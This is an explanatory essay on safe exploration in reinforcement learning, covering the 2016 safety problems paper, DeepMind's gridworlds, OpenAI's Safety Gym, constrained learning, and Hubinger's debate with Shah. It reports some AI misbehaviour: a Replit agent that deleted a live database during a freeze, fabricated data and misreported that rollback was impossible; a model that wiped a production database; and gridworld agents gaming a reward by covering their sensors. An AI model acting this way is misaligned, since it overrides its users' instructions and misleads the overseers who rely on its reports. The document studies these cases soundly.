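# Safe exploration as an AI safety problem

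## What "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said about exploration

Safe exploration is the problem of how a machine that learns by trial and error can try unfamiliar actions without doing harm that outweighs what it learns. The standard example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment to find the best way to mop but must not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in which researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set out five research problems, including safe exploration. Olah (2016) announced the paper on 22 June 2016 in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, calling the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

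### Learning by trial and error

The robot learns by reinforcement learning. The robot is the agent, and the office is its environment. After each step, the agent receives a number called the reward, which measures how well it is doing. The robot gains points for cleaning a patch of floor and loses points for breaking a lamp. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Training is usually divided into episodes, each a single run of the agent in its environment. After each episode, the experimenters reset the environment and the agent starts again.

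An agent gets rewards only for the actions it takes, so one that always does what looks best may settle on a mediocre way of mopping after two tries and never discover a better one. It therefore has to explore, which means taking actions that do not currently look best in order to learn about the environment. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy choice. On most steps the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, and on a small fraction of steps, ε, it picks among all its actions at random.

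Suppose such an agent is next to a trap, a state that it cannot leave and in which it does badly permanently. It has four possible moves and already knows which one leads into the trap. It avoids that move on 90% of steps, but on the other 10% it picks at random from all four, so its risk of falling in is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, or 2.5%, per step. Over 100 steps beside the trap, its chance of staying out is 0.975^100, or about 8%, so it falls in with a probability of about 92%. Exploring less only delays this. With ε at 1% instead of 10%, the probability reaches 92% after about 1,000 steps. Knowing which move is dangerous doesn't protect the agent on random steps, because the random draw ignores what it knows.

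How much an exploratory mistake matters depends on whether the agent can start over. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, describes absorbing states, which lead only back to themselves and yield no further reward. In episodic training, an agent that reaches one starts a new episode. This is how video games work, but a helicopter that crashes can't be reset in the same way.

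Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can reach every state from every other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) wrote in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that in such an environment "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They objected that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place.

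Without that assumption the usual guarantees fail. Theorists often judge a learner by its regret, the total reward it loses during learning compared with the best policy. If each step outside the trap earns one point and each step inside earns nothing, an agent that falls in at step 40 of 1,000 has a regret of about 960, and it cannot recover any of that. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal version of the difficulty, called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one that brings high reward forever and one that brings low reward forever. Nothing in its experience tells them apart, so it can only guess unless it gets some knowledge from outside.

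Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents guaranteed to eventually perform as well as possible in any computable environment, from whatever situation they have ended up in. To have this guarantee, an agent must keep trying everything. Cohen and his co-authors proved that, unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever, such an agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated" (no longer able to reach its own destruction) with probability 1. They take this as a sign that the problem will not fade as AI advances. However, the proof covers only learners that explore enough to have the guarantee, and developers don't have to build such learners. A learner that starts with sound beliefs about water and electricity can give up the guarantee and leave those beliefs untested.

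### Where the accident comes from

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from a machine learning system. They sort accidents by where in the design process things went wrong.

In the first class, the designers wrote down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room may knock over a vase in its way, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision. In the second class, the designers know the right objective, or know whom to ask, but checking it often is impractical. The robot cannot ask everyone in the building about every object on the floor, so it has to extrapolate, and it may throw away a stray phone as if it were a candy wrapper. In the third class, the objective is right, and an agent with perfect beliefs would behave correctly, but the agent bases its decisions on too little data, badly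 chosen data or too crude a model.

Safe exploration belongs to the third class, together with robustness to distributional shift, which concerns how a system handles situations unlike those it trained on. If the designers did include a penalty for short circuits in the reward, a robot that understood outlets would keep its mop away from them. The robot in the example does not understand outlets yet, and its algorithm can learn about them only by trying. In an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, Amodei compared this to a child who has never touched a stove and presses the button, and who may burn someone even while learning in the right way.

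An accident's class depends on the reward, so the same event can fall into different classes. If the designers left electrical damage out of the reward, the mop in the outlet is an accident of the first class, because even a fully informed robot would do it again whenever doing so saved a second. The paper addresses exploration whose "negative or irrecoverable" consequences outweigh its long-term value, so a few mugs cracked during learning need not count as a failure.

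### Why the usual methods are dangerous

Common exploration methods, such as epsilon-greedy and R-max, take no account of danger. R-max explores optimistically, treating any action that the agent has not tried often enough as if it gave the maximum possible reward. If an R-max agent beside the trap had tried the three safe moves but not the fourth, the fourth would look best and the agent would enter the trap, unless the safe moves already gave the maximum reward. Its risk would therefore be far higher than 2.5%.

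Some more sophisticated methods explore coherently, meaning the agent commits to one unfamiliar way of behaving for many steps. Amodei and colleagues warn that this could do even greater harm than random moves. Suppose the trap were ten steps away, in a direction that the agent's best policy never takes. For an epsilon-greedy agent, the chance of making ten random moves in a row in that direction is 0.025^10, or about one in ten quadrillion. An agent that commits to the direction for ten steps reaches the trap on its first attempt.

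Danger is often predictable. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. It takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. Whether a more capable learner would avoid exploration accidents without further safety work depends largely on how widely this example generalizes.

Engineers in 2016 mostly dealt with unsafe exploration by writing rules by hand. They might program a robot helicopter to override its learned policy and climb whenever it came too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. An agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation can fail in many more ways, and a rule protects only against a failure that somebody thought of. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted a more principled approach.

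### Six routes and their limits

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes six approaches to safe exploration and does not claim that any of them is new. Safe exploration was arguably the most studied of the paper's five problems, and Amodei told an interviewer that the section was mainly a summary of earlier work.

Risk-sensitive criteria change what the agent maximises. Instead of expected total reward, it might maximise its worst-case result, keep the probability of a very bad result small, or penalise variance. Suppose a policy earns 10 points 99% of the time and loses 500 points 1% of the time. Its expected reward is 4.9, so an ordinary learner prefers it to a safe policy worth 4, while a learner that maximises its worst-case result chooses the safe policy. In 2016 nobody had tested these methods with deep neural networks. A risk-sensitive criterion also can help only if the agent's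 estimates already include the 1% chance of catastrophe, and an agent that has never encountered the catastrophe may have no reason to include it.

Demonstrations reduce the need to explore because the agent starts from expert examples of near-optimal behaviour. If it must learn more, its designers can limit how far it strays from that baseline. Language-model agents now start in a similar way. In *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training them, a model first imitates recorded runs of a stronger teacher, then learns through reinforcement learning to recover from errors and try alternative paths. However, an agent that stays close to its examples finds little that is new. According to *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), reinforcement learning for such agents mostly refines behaviour that the pretrained model already supports. The paper proposes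 making the agent explore more widely, which works against using demonstrations to restrain it.

In simulation, an agent can make mistakes without causing real harm. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would always be necessary, because no simulator captures every complex situation. They suggested that an agent might learn about danger in simulation and then act more conservatively outside it. Simulation has become the main approach for language-model agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that production databases, live websites and financial interfaces cannot withstand an agent's exploration during training. Developers instead run the agent in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that they can discard after use. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, report that Amazon's sandbox service created 3.1 million sandboxes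 for 122 training runs of coding agents in two weeks, or about 25,000 a run, with as many as 11,858 in use at once. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. An agent can recover from deleting a database in a sandbox, because the next sandbox has a fresh copy. But this also means that the agent learns in an environment where deletion has no lasting consequences, unless its designers penalise deletion in the reward.

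Bounded exploration lets the agent explore freely within a region where even the worst action does limited or reversible harm. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, because a person or another policy has time to rescue it. Moldovan and Abbeel formalized the idea by calling a policy safe at level δ if, whenever the experimenter stops it, the agent can still return to its starting point with probability at least δ. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. They therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, but that also rules out some safe exploration. Their definition of safety also allows harm that leaves the agent able to return, such as a helicopter hitting a bystander and then flying home.

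A trusted policy can take the place of a known safe region. The agent may try any action from which that policy could recover. For example, it may dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy can pull out in time. This requires a reliable policy and a model of the environment that is accurate even where the agent has not yet been, which is where the model is most likely to be wrong.

The last route is human oversight, in which a person checks potentially unsafe actions. An exploring agent may propose too many actions, or propose them too quickly, for anyone to review. It would also have to judge which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it would need something safe to do while it waits for an answer. Later figures from coding agents suggest that reviewers' attention is another weakness, though they come from everyday use and not from training. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming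 agent, can ask its user to approve commands one at a time, and according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the figures to justify a change in its own product, and engineers on a live system may well be more careful than testers with no code of their own at stake, but these caveats do less to explain the decline over a session.

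One answer is for the agent to ask for help rarely, and only in unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues design an agent that measures how far its current situation is from those it has met before. When the situation is unfamiliar, it asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Over time, both the rate of questions and the agent's average regret (its shortfall against the mentor) go to zero, even where errors are irreparable and nobody resets the environment. The proof assumes that lessons carry over between similar situations, and the guarantee weakens quickly as more numbers are needed to describe a situation. With n numbers, the bound on total regret over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For n = 10, ignoring constants, the bound on average regret falls only by about half after a million steps.

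Amodei and colleagues called for a suite of toy environments to compare such methods, in which careless agents would be harmed but a clever agent could predict and avoid the catastrophes. Helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations already did this to some extent, but their dangers might be so specific that an agent could memorize them and remain careless elsewhere. The suite should therefore contain conceptually distinct pitfalls, both physical and abstract. The eventual goal was a single architecture that could learn to avoid catastrophe in every environment. DeepMind published a set of test environments for safety problems in 2017, and OpenAI published one for exploration in 2019.

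## Two tests of harm during learning

### The island

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presents nine small environments that illustrate eight safety problems. Each is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, and on each step the agent tries to move one cell left, right, up or down. In the safe exploration environment, a robot on an island has to walk to a goal cell without touching the water. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and ends the episode. The robot loses one point per step, so a ten-step walk to the goal scores 40. If the robot enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends. An episode also ends after 100 steps.

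At every step, the agent receives a second number, its distance to the nearest water cell, counted in horizontal and vertical moves. The agent should maximise its reward while keeping this number above zero, even during learning. This requirement is a side constraint, a condition separate from the reward. Leike and colleagues preferred it here to other definitions of safe exploration, such as Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to return to its starting point.

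The distance signal gives the agent enough information to avoid every drowning. One move changes the distance by at most one, so an agent that reads 2 or more can move in any direction without entering the water. When the reading drops to 1, the agent can go back the way it came. An agent that starts at least two cells from the water and follows this rule never enters it, though it may miss a shorter route along the shore. But someone has to tell the agent that a reading of 0 is bad before it first reaches 0.

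Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. A2C adjusts its policy directly, making actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. Rainbow estimates the value of each action and chooses epsilon-greedily, with ε falling from 100% to 1% over 900,000 steps. The researchers trained each algorithm 20 times with different random seeds, for a million steps each time, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times while learning. They made no use of the distance signal because neither had a mechanism for treating it as a limit.

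A million steps make at least 10,000 episodes, so 100 drownings would be a failure rate of at most 1%. That is respectable in a simulation, but with real robots it would mean 100 broken machines.

Another environment in the suite shows a different way for exploration to go wrong. A flask of whisky stands in the agent's path to a gold coin. Drinking it earns 5 points but makes the agent choose 90% of its later moves at random, so it takes far longer to reach the coin. Rainbow learned to drink because its update rule estimates an action's value as if the agent will act optimally afterwards, ignoring its random moves. When the experimenters switched Rainbow to Sarsa, a rule that estimates value from what the agent actually does next, it learned to walk around the flask without any safety constraint.

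### Robustness and specification

Each environment in the suite has two scoring functions. The agent receives the reward function, while a hidden performance function measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call an environment a robustness problem if the two functions are identical, because the difficulty then lies in earning the reward, and a specification problem if they differ. In one specification environment, the agent is supposed to water tomato plants and earns reward for every tomato that looks watered. It can put a bucket over its head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered, and both algorithms learned to do this.

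"AI Safety Gridworlds" classifies safe exploration as a robustness problem, along with self-modification (the whisky environment), adversaries and distributional shift. In the island environment, the designers want the robot to reach the goal quickly. They reward it for exactly that, and a robot that drowns never collects the 50 points for reaching the goal.

Leike and colleagues suggest that safety research should give specification problems higher priority than robustness problems. An agent that becomes more robust usually earns more reward, so any agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems. Specification problems lack this "self-correcting property". For example, a more skilful agent in the tomato garden would only find the bucket sooner.

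The island results support this argument only in part. Both algorithms learned to avoid the water, but only by drowning. An incentive can change an agent's behaviour only once the agent has some evidence about what earns reward, and these two algorithms started with none. A similar problem appeared in the suite's lava environment, where the agents learned to cross a lava lake by a bridge and the experimenters then moved the bridge by one cell. Rainbow scored an average of −72.5 and A2C −78.5 in the altered version, sometimes running straight at the lava. More robust agents would have earned more, but nothing in training had made these agents robust to a change they had not yet encountered. The argument is more convincing for an agent that already knows what water does to electronics, because it can act on the incentive before its first accident.

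The island also has two limits as a test. One is that the final reward does not record harm done while learning. An agent that drowned three hundred times can end up with the same policy and score as one that drowned three times. The hidden performance function is identical to the reward here, so Leike and colleagues had to plot the water entries separately. Even the total reward over all of training would count a broken robot only as lost points. Suppose the agent loses 50 points each time it drowns. A hundred drownings lose it 5,000 points, but if they reveal a route that is one step shorter, it gains 10,000 points over the next 10,000 episodes and ends up with more reward overall. A designer who still objects to the drownings wants something that the reward leaves out, which by the suite's own definitions makes the problem partly one of specification.

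The other limit is that the test resets after every drowning. The agent gets an intact robot and keeps what it has learned, so no mistake is permanent and the water is not a trap. With one robot and no reset, the first drowning would also end the learning.

### Safety Gym and constrained learning

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) made the harm done during learning part of the evaluation. It is a set of simulated robot environments, larger and more varied than the island, and in that respect closer to the test suite that Amodei and colleagues had called for in 2016. Amodei was also one of its three creators. The accompanying paper, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposes constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state the problem. The agent gets a reward for its task and, separately, a cost for unsafe behaviour:

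maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and c_t is 1 if the robot does something unsafe at that step and 0 otherwise. E is the average over episodes under the agent's policy, and d is a limit the designers choose. In the experiments, an episode lasted 1,000 steps and d was 25, so a policy counted as safe if it averaged no more than 25 unsafe steps per episode.

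A simpler method would be to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step. OpenAI explains the drawback with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is too low compared with what trips pay, reckless driving is profitable, and if it is too high, the car may learn nothing. The designers cannot calculate the right fine beforehand. In constrained learning, they choose an acceptable collision rate instead, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

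Ray and colleagues also rejected the definition that counts an agent as safe if it can undo everything it does. That rule forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

The adaptive fine is the core of the Lagrangian method. It replaces the constrained problem with a single quantity, L = (expected reward) − λ × (expected cost − d), where λ is the fine per unsafe step and can't go below zero. Training then repeats four steps:

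1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record rewards and costs.
2. Compare the average cost per episode with d.
3. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit, and lower it if the cost is below.
4. Adjust the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that earns 20 points with 60 unsafe steps, or a detour that earns 12 points with 10 unsafe steps. The shortcut is the better choice until λ, the penalty per unsafe step, passes 0.16, where both routes are worth 10.4 points. Let λ start at zero and change each round by 0.001 times the average number of unsafe steps minus the limit of 25. Each round on the shortcut raises λ by 0.035, so the robot takes the shortcut for five rounds before it switches. Each round on the detour lowers λ by 0.015, so within two rounds the shortcut is attractive again. In the long run the robot takes the shortcut 30%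 of the time, which gives an average of exactly 25 unsafe steps.

Real policies change more gradually than this one, but the example shows two features of the method. The fine rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so an agent that starts out careless does some damage before the method restrains it. And because the constraint applies to an average, it allows some episodes with a cost of 60 as long as other episodes have costs low enough to keep the average within the limit.

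### What the Safety Gym scores measured

Safety Gym has three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. The three tasks for each robot are reaching a goal, pressing the right button and pushing a box. With two levels of difficulty, this makes 18 environments, and another nine without hazards are for debugging. The hazards include forbidden areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing one safe path.

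For each training run, Ray and colleagues measured the policy's reward and cost, as well as the cost rate, which is the number of unsafe steps during training divided by the total number of steps. The cost rate is a form of regret, and it includes the early episodes that a final score leaves out. They acknowledged that a very long run can average away a bad start, and that sharp swings in cost can produce the same rate as steady behaviour.

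They compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which tries to enforce the limit throughout training by recalculating the penalty from scratch at each update. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that PPO scores 1.0. Violation is how far the cost exceeds the limit at the end of training.

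| Measure | PPO | TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 1.0 | 1.094 | 0.784 | 0.24 | 0.331 |
| Violation at the end | 1.0 | 1.132 | 0.593 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Cost rate over training | 1.0 | 1.004 | 0.646 | 0.245 | 0.265 |

By the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian had removed about 97% of PPO's excess cost, but over the whole of training it had still taken about a quarter as many unsafe steps as PPO. The two figures are not directly comparable, because violation counts only the cost above the limit while the cost rate counts every unsafe step. If PPO averaged 100 unsafe steps per episode, a relative rate of 0.245 would mean 24.5, just inside the limit. However, the limit is generous. A run that met it on average could include 250,000 unsafe steps over the 10 million steps used to train Point and Car, or 2.5 million over the 100 million used to train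 Doggo. An unsafe step in Safety Gym is therefore closer to minor damage than to a catastrophe.

PPO-Lagrangian also lost three quarters of the reward. Its normalised return with Doggo was 0.0, although ordinary PPO had learned to walk and complete tasks with the same robot. Its low cost there may therefore come partly from the robot doing very little. CPO kept more of the reward but exceeded the limit in almost every environment, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. This result contradicted an earlier paper on CPO led by Achiam, one of Ray's co-authors. Small differences in the table mean little because the experiments used only three random seeds per environment and settings tuned by hand.

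TRPO earned somewhat more reward than PPO and exceeded the cost limit by somewhat more. Being better at the task did not make it safer, and there was no reason to expect it to, because neither algorithm's reward accounts for the hazards. In DeepMind's terms, an unconstrained agent in Safety Gym has a specification problem. Adding the constraint turns it into a robustness problem, in which the agent has the right objective but must still learn what is dangerous. Ray and colleagues saw a basic limit for model-free learners (those that don't build a model of their environment) that also keep no store of past experience. Such learners "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

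Constrained learning still requires someone to write the cost function, so critics object that it only moves the alignment problem (making an agent behave as its user intends) from the reward to the cost. A cost function can leave something out. In Safety Gym's easier goal-reaching environments, for example, the robot can hit a vase without penalty. The omission is deliberate, but a designer who forgot to penalise hitting the vase would get the same behaviour.

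Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn reward functions. They also conjecture that separating "do"s from "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn and to carry over to new tasks. A reward for assembling widgets is little help in learning to assemble anything else, whereas a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. This is a good reason to keep rewards and costs separate, but the original difficulty remains, since a learned cost function can be wrong too. Ray and colleagues did not test the conjecture, because they wrote all the costs in their experiments by hand.

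### Later results on violations during training

The 2019 scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *GUARD*, a later benchmark, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe Safety Gym as the best-known library of its kind but note that it lacked drones and robot arms and supported only three safe learning methods. They also note that TRPO-Lagrangian is not theoretically guaranteed to meet its constraints.

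Much longer training has not eliminated harm during learning. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained seven safe learning methods for 500 million steps on eight simulated tasks with three levels of difficulty, again with a cost limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian finished within the limit in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two. They also measured how far four of the methods exceeded the limit during training on the easiest level. In a task where a humanoid robot has to move forward without speeding, all four met the limit by the end, but three had broken it earlier in training. The fourth, FOCOPS, barely learned the task. P3O exceeded the limit there by an average of more than the limit itself. It was also the fastest learner of the four across the eight tasks, judged by how early it reached high reward.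 In two navigation tasks every method broke the limit noticeably, because the agent had to discover which behaviour was unsafe before it could avoid it. In *SteinGate* (2026), which proposes a rival method, the Lagrangian baselines also stayed above the cost limit for long stretches of training.

Methods that start with more knowledge do much better. One such method uses a safety filter, which checks each action the agent proposes and overrides dangerous ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no violations during training on two tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, when the filter was valid. A filter that relied on an error-prone learned estimate allowed some violations, but fewer than ordinary methods did.

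*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, an agent that starts with a cautious policy known to be safe, obtained from a simulator or recorded data. The agent also learns a model of its environment and estimates how uncertain the model is. Before each action, it adds up the cost so far in the episode, the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy, and a margin for uncertainty. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 15, the predicted further cost is 6 and the margin is 5. The total is 26, so the agent may not try the action. Once more data has reduced the margin to 2, the total is 23 and it may. The agent can also try riskier behaviour inside its learned model, where mistakes do no harm.

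SOOPER limits harm during learning by relying on a cautious policy that developers supply before the agent starts exploring. It stayed within its safety limit throughout learning on all five tasks in the main comparison, some of them from Safety Gym. Wendl and colleagues also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car learned to earn about twice the reward of the cautious policy without breaking the limit. They also proved that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the limit in every episode, provided that the cautious policy is safe and the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are sound. Learning from a single run without resets remains an open problem for the method.

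## Hubinger's argument that avoiding accidental mistakes is a capability problem

When OpenAI introduced Safety Gym, it described a self-driving car that could learn to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked why this would not happen naturally, since being careful should help an agent get reward. He gave his answer in early 2020 in "Exploring Safe Exploration", which MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* describes as clarifying an earlier essay, "Safe Exploration and Corrigibility". Hubinger recommends reading the later essay first.

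Hubinger was responding to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who had said that safe exploration in machine learning usually means the agent doesn't make a mistake, even by accident. Hubinger objected that whether something is an accident depends on whose standard one applies.

### Three meanings of "accident"

To an engineer outside the system, an accident is any failure they did not intend. This very broad definition is close to the one Amodei and colleagues used in 2016. It includes failures unrelated to exploration, such as a robot disabling its own vision so that it sees no mess. If safe exploration meant avoiding every such accident, it would include most of AI safety.

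For the model, an accident is a failure that it did not intend and would not endorse afterwards, so only a model with intentions can have one. Hubinger has in mind a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself pursues a goal. Developers select a model because it does well on the base objective, which is what training optimises, but the model may acquire a different goal. Hubinger discussed this possibility at length on the podcast AXRP (2021). For example, a robot trained to tidy an office might acquire the goal of an empty floor. If it trips over a cable while carrying a visitor's bag to the rubbish, the trip is an accident by the robot's own standard, but it means to throw the bag away.

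Hubinger considers this the most sensible of the three meanings, but concludes that avoiding such accidents is a capability problem. A model that rarely fails by its own standard is good at achieving its goals, even in unfamiliar situations, and developers of powerful models are already trying to build models like that. Avoiding these accidents also doesn't clearly make a model safer. For example, a robot that no longer trips takes out more rubbish, which makes it more capable but not clearly safer.

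The last possible standard is the loss function, the formula that scores the model during training. In reinforcement learning, an accident would then be any behaviour that earns a very low reward. Every failure to generalise (to behave well in situations unlike those in training) would be an accident, and Hubinger concludes that safe exploration would just be the problem of generalisation. This goes slightly too far, because the epsilon-greedy agent beside the trap falls in through a random move even though it has learned correctly which move to avoid.

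### Two deleted databases

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a live service's production database after mistaking it for a test environment. Backups restored only part of the data, and the rest was permanently lost.

This was plainly an accident by the engineer's standard. It was also an accident by the model's standard if the model believed it was working on a test copy. A model better at telling the two environments apart would have avoided it, which supports Hubinger's argument. It is less clear whether this was an accident by the standard of the loss function, because wiping a test database can be a normal step in a task in a training sandbox, where the same command might have earned a good score.

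A better-known case is harder to classify. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's AI coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", erasing data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent had repeatedly been told not to make changes. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but the blogger Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

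If the agent had lost track of the freeze, the deletion was an accident by its own standard, and a more capable agent would have been less likely to cause it. If it knew about the freeze and went ahead, the deletion may not have been an accident. The agent's explanation doesn't settle which happened. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent said it had "panicked" and admitted a catastrophic error of judgment, but it had also produced fake data and was wrong about the rollback.

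Both agents were in ordinary use, and neither is reported to have deleted the data in order to learn something. A definition of safe exploration based on accidents alone would therefore include failures that involve no exploration.

### Exploration within and across episodes

Hubinger's own definition relies on a distinction Shah drew in reply to the earlier essay. In within-episode exploration, an agent gathers information during one run to do better in that same run. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Its developers varied properties of the game during training, including the health of a monster called Roshan, and the system learned to go and check Roshan's health in the current match. In across-episode exploration, the learning algorithm tries different behaviour in different training runs to find out what earns reward.

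Ordinary training encourages only within-episode exploration. Suppose a self-driving car starts each episode without information about whether the road is icy. It can brake gently at the start to test its grip, but it loses 1 point for the delay. If one road in ten is icy, and a car that has not checked crashes on ice and loses 100 points, checking avoids an average loss of 10 points. A car trained to maximise its reward in each episode will therefore learn to check.

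Now suppose the car gathers data on crashes by taking a bend much too fast. It loses 100 points in this episode, and the lesson is useful only in later ones. Training that optimizes each episode's reward separately gives the car no reason to do this. Designers who want the data have to make the car try unpromising actions, for example by adding random moves or a bonus for varied behaviour.

Hubinger argues that safe exploration research is about reducing the reward lost to this added exploration, and proposes defining the field as "improving across-episode exploration". The problem is most serious in online learning, where a system keeps learning while in use and may crash a real car to get more data about crashes. Better driving alone would not prevent such a crash, because the added exploration can override what the system has already learned.

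A more efficient learner, however, would need fewer crashes to learn the same lesson. A researcher who had worked on Safety Gym made this point in the discussion, joking that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. The researcher argued that, for now, most gains in learning efficiency are probably also gains in safe exploration. The researcher also doubted that a sharp line separates accidents from other undesirable behaviour. For example, a robot arm should avoid both crashing into a table and moving in ways that wear it out faster than necessary.

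The same researcher expected the boundaries between episodes to disappear eventually, since people learn without them. Hubinger agreed that the two kinds of exploration would then merge. But he would still distinguish exploration that training rewards from exploration that designers have to add, and he suggested calling them "inner" and "outer" exploration.

### Shah's replies

Shah answered that he was only reporting how machine learning researchers use the term, not recommending the accident definition. He thought safety researchers should avoid giving an established term a second meaning. Hubinger accepted the correction and changed the wording of his essay.

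Shah agreed that the definition would not make sense for powerful AI systems, because it judges mistakes from the perspective of an engineer outside the system. But he thought it suited the systems of the time. Engineers who want to train a car without any collisions know what a collision is, and they can use that knowledge to guide training, for example by having a person or a safety filter block dangerous actions. Shah cited four papers that take this approach and argued that neither they nor the algorithms in Safety Gym improved exploration from the agent's own perspective.

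This limits Hubinger's argument. He applies the model's standard to conclude that avoiding accidents is a capability problem, but the researchers he was describing applied the engineer's. His objection that the engineer's standard covers most of AI safety is also much weaker if that standard applies only to harm done while learning.

Shah then asked for an example of an accidental mistake that isn't bad across-episode exploration, or the reverse. Hubinger gave none, because he doubted that "accidental mistake" was a meaningful concept. The deletion by Claude Opus 5 is an example of the first, since it was an accident during ordinary use. An example of the second is a warehouse robot that has no accidents but spends half its training revisiting corridors it knows to be empty. So the definitions differ, though they mostly cover the same events in Safety Gym, where robots hit things while learning.

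Hubinger counts Safety Gym's cost limit as part of the base objective, stated in a slightly different form. On that view, constrained learning is mainly a way for designers to tell the agent what they want, and it is a safe exploration method only to the extent that it restrains exploration across episodes.

Another commenter proposed treating all the episodes as one long decision problem and requiring low total regret. If a single catastrophe would add more regret than everything else combined, a learner can keep its regret low only by staying safe while it gathers information. Safe exploration would then have the same goal as learning in general. This fits well with Hubinger's view that safe exploration is a capability problem, but the proposal assumes that low regret is achievable, which may not be true in an environment with traps.

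### A button with no way back

In a numerical version of the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent has a safe action that pays 0.5 points per step and a button that it has never pressed. Pressing the button pays 1 point per step forever in one possible world and nothing forever in another. In both worlds, the agent cannot return to the safe action after pressing. The two worlds look the same until the agent presses the button, so when it presses cannot depend on which world it is in.

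Let the agent act for 1,000 steps and press after k of them. In the good world the best policy presses at once, so the agent loses 0.5 points for each of the k steps it waited. In the bad world the best policy never presses, so the agent loses 0.5 points for each of the remaining steps. The two regrets add up to the same number whatever k is:

0.5k + 0.5(1,000 − k) = 500

The regret is therefore at least 250 in one of the two worlds. Choosing k at random doesn't help, because the average regrets in the two worlds also add up to 500. Over T steps the regret in one world is at least 0.25T, so the average loss per step there stays at least 0.25. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes the same point with a pair of environments where every algorithm's regret must grow in proportion to time in at least one of the two. If the agent could undo the press, it would try the button once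 and lose at most half a point.

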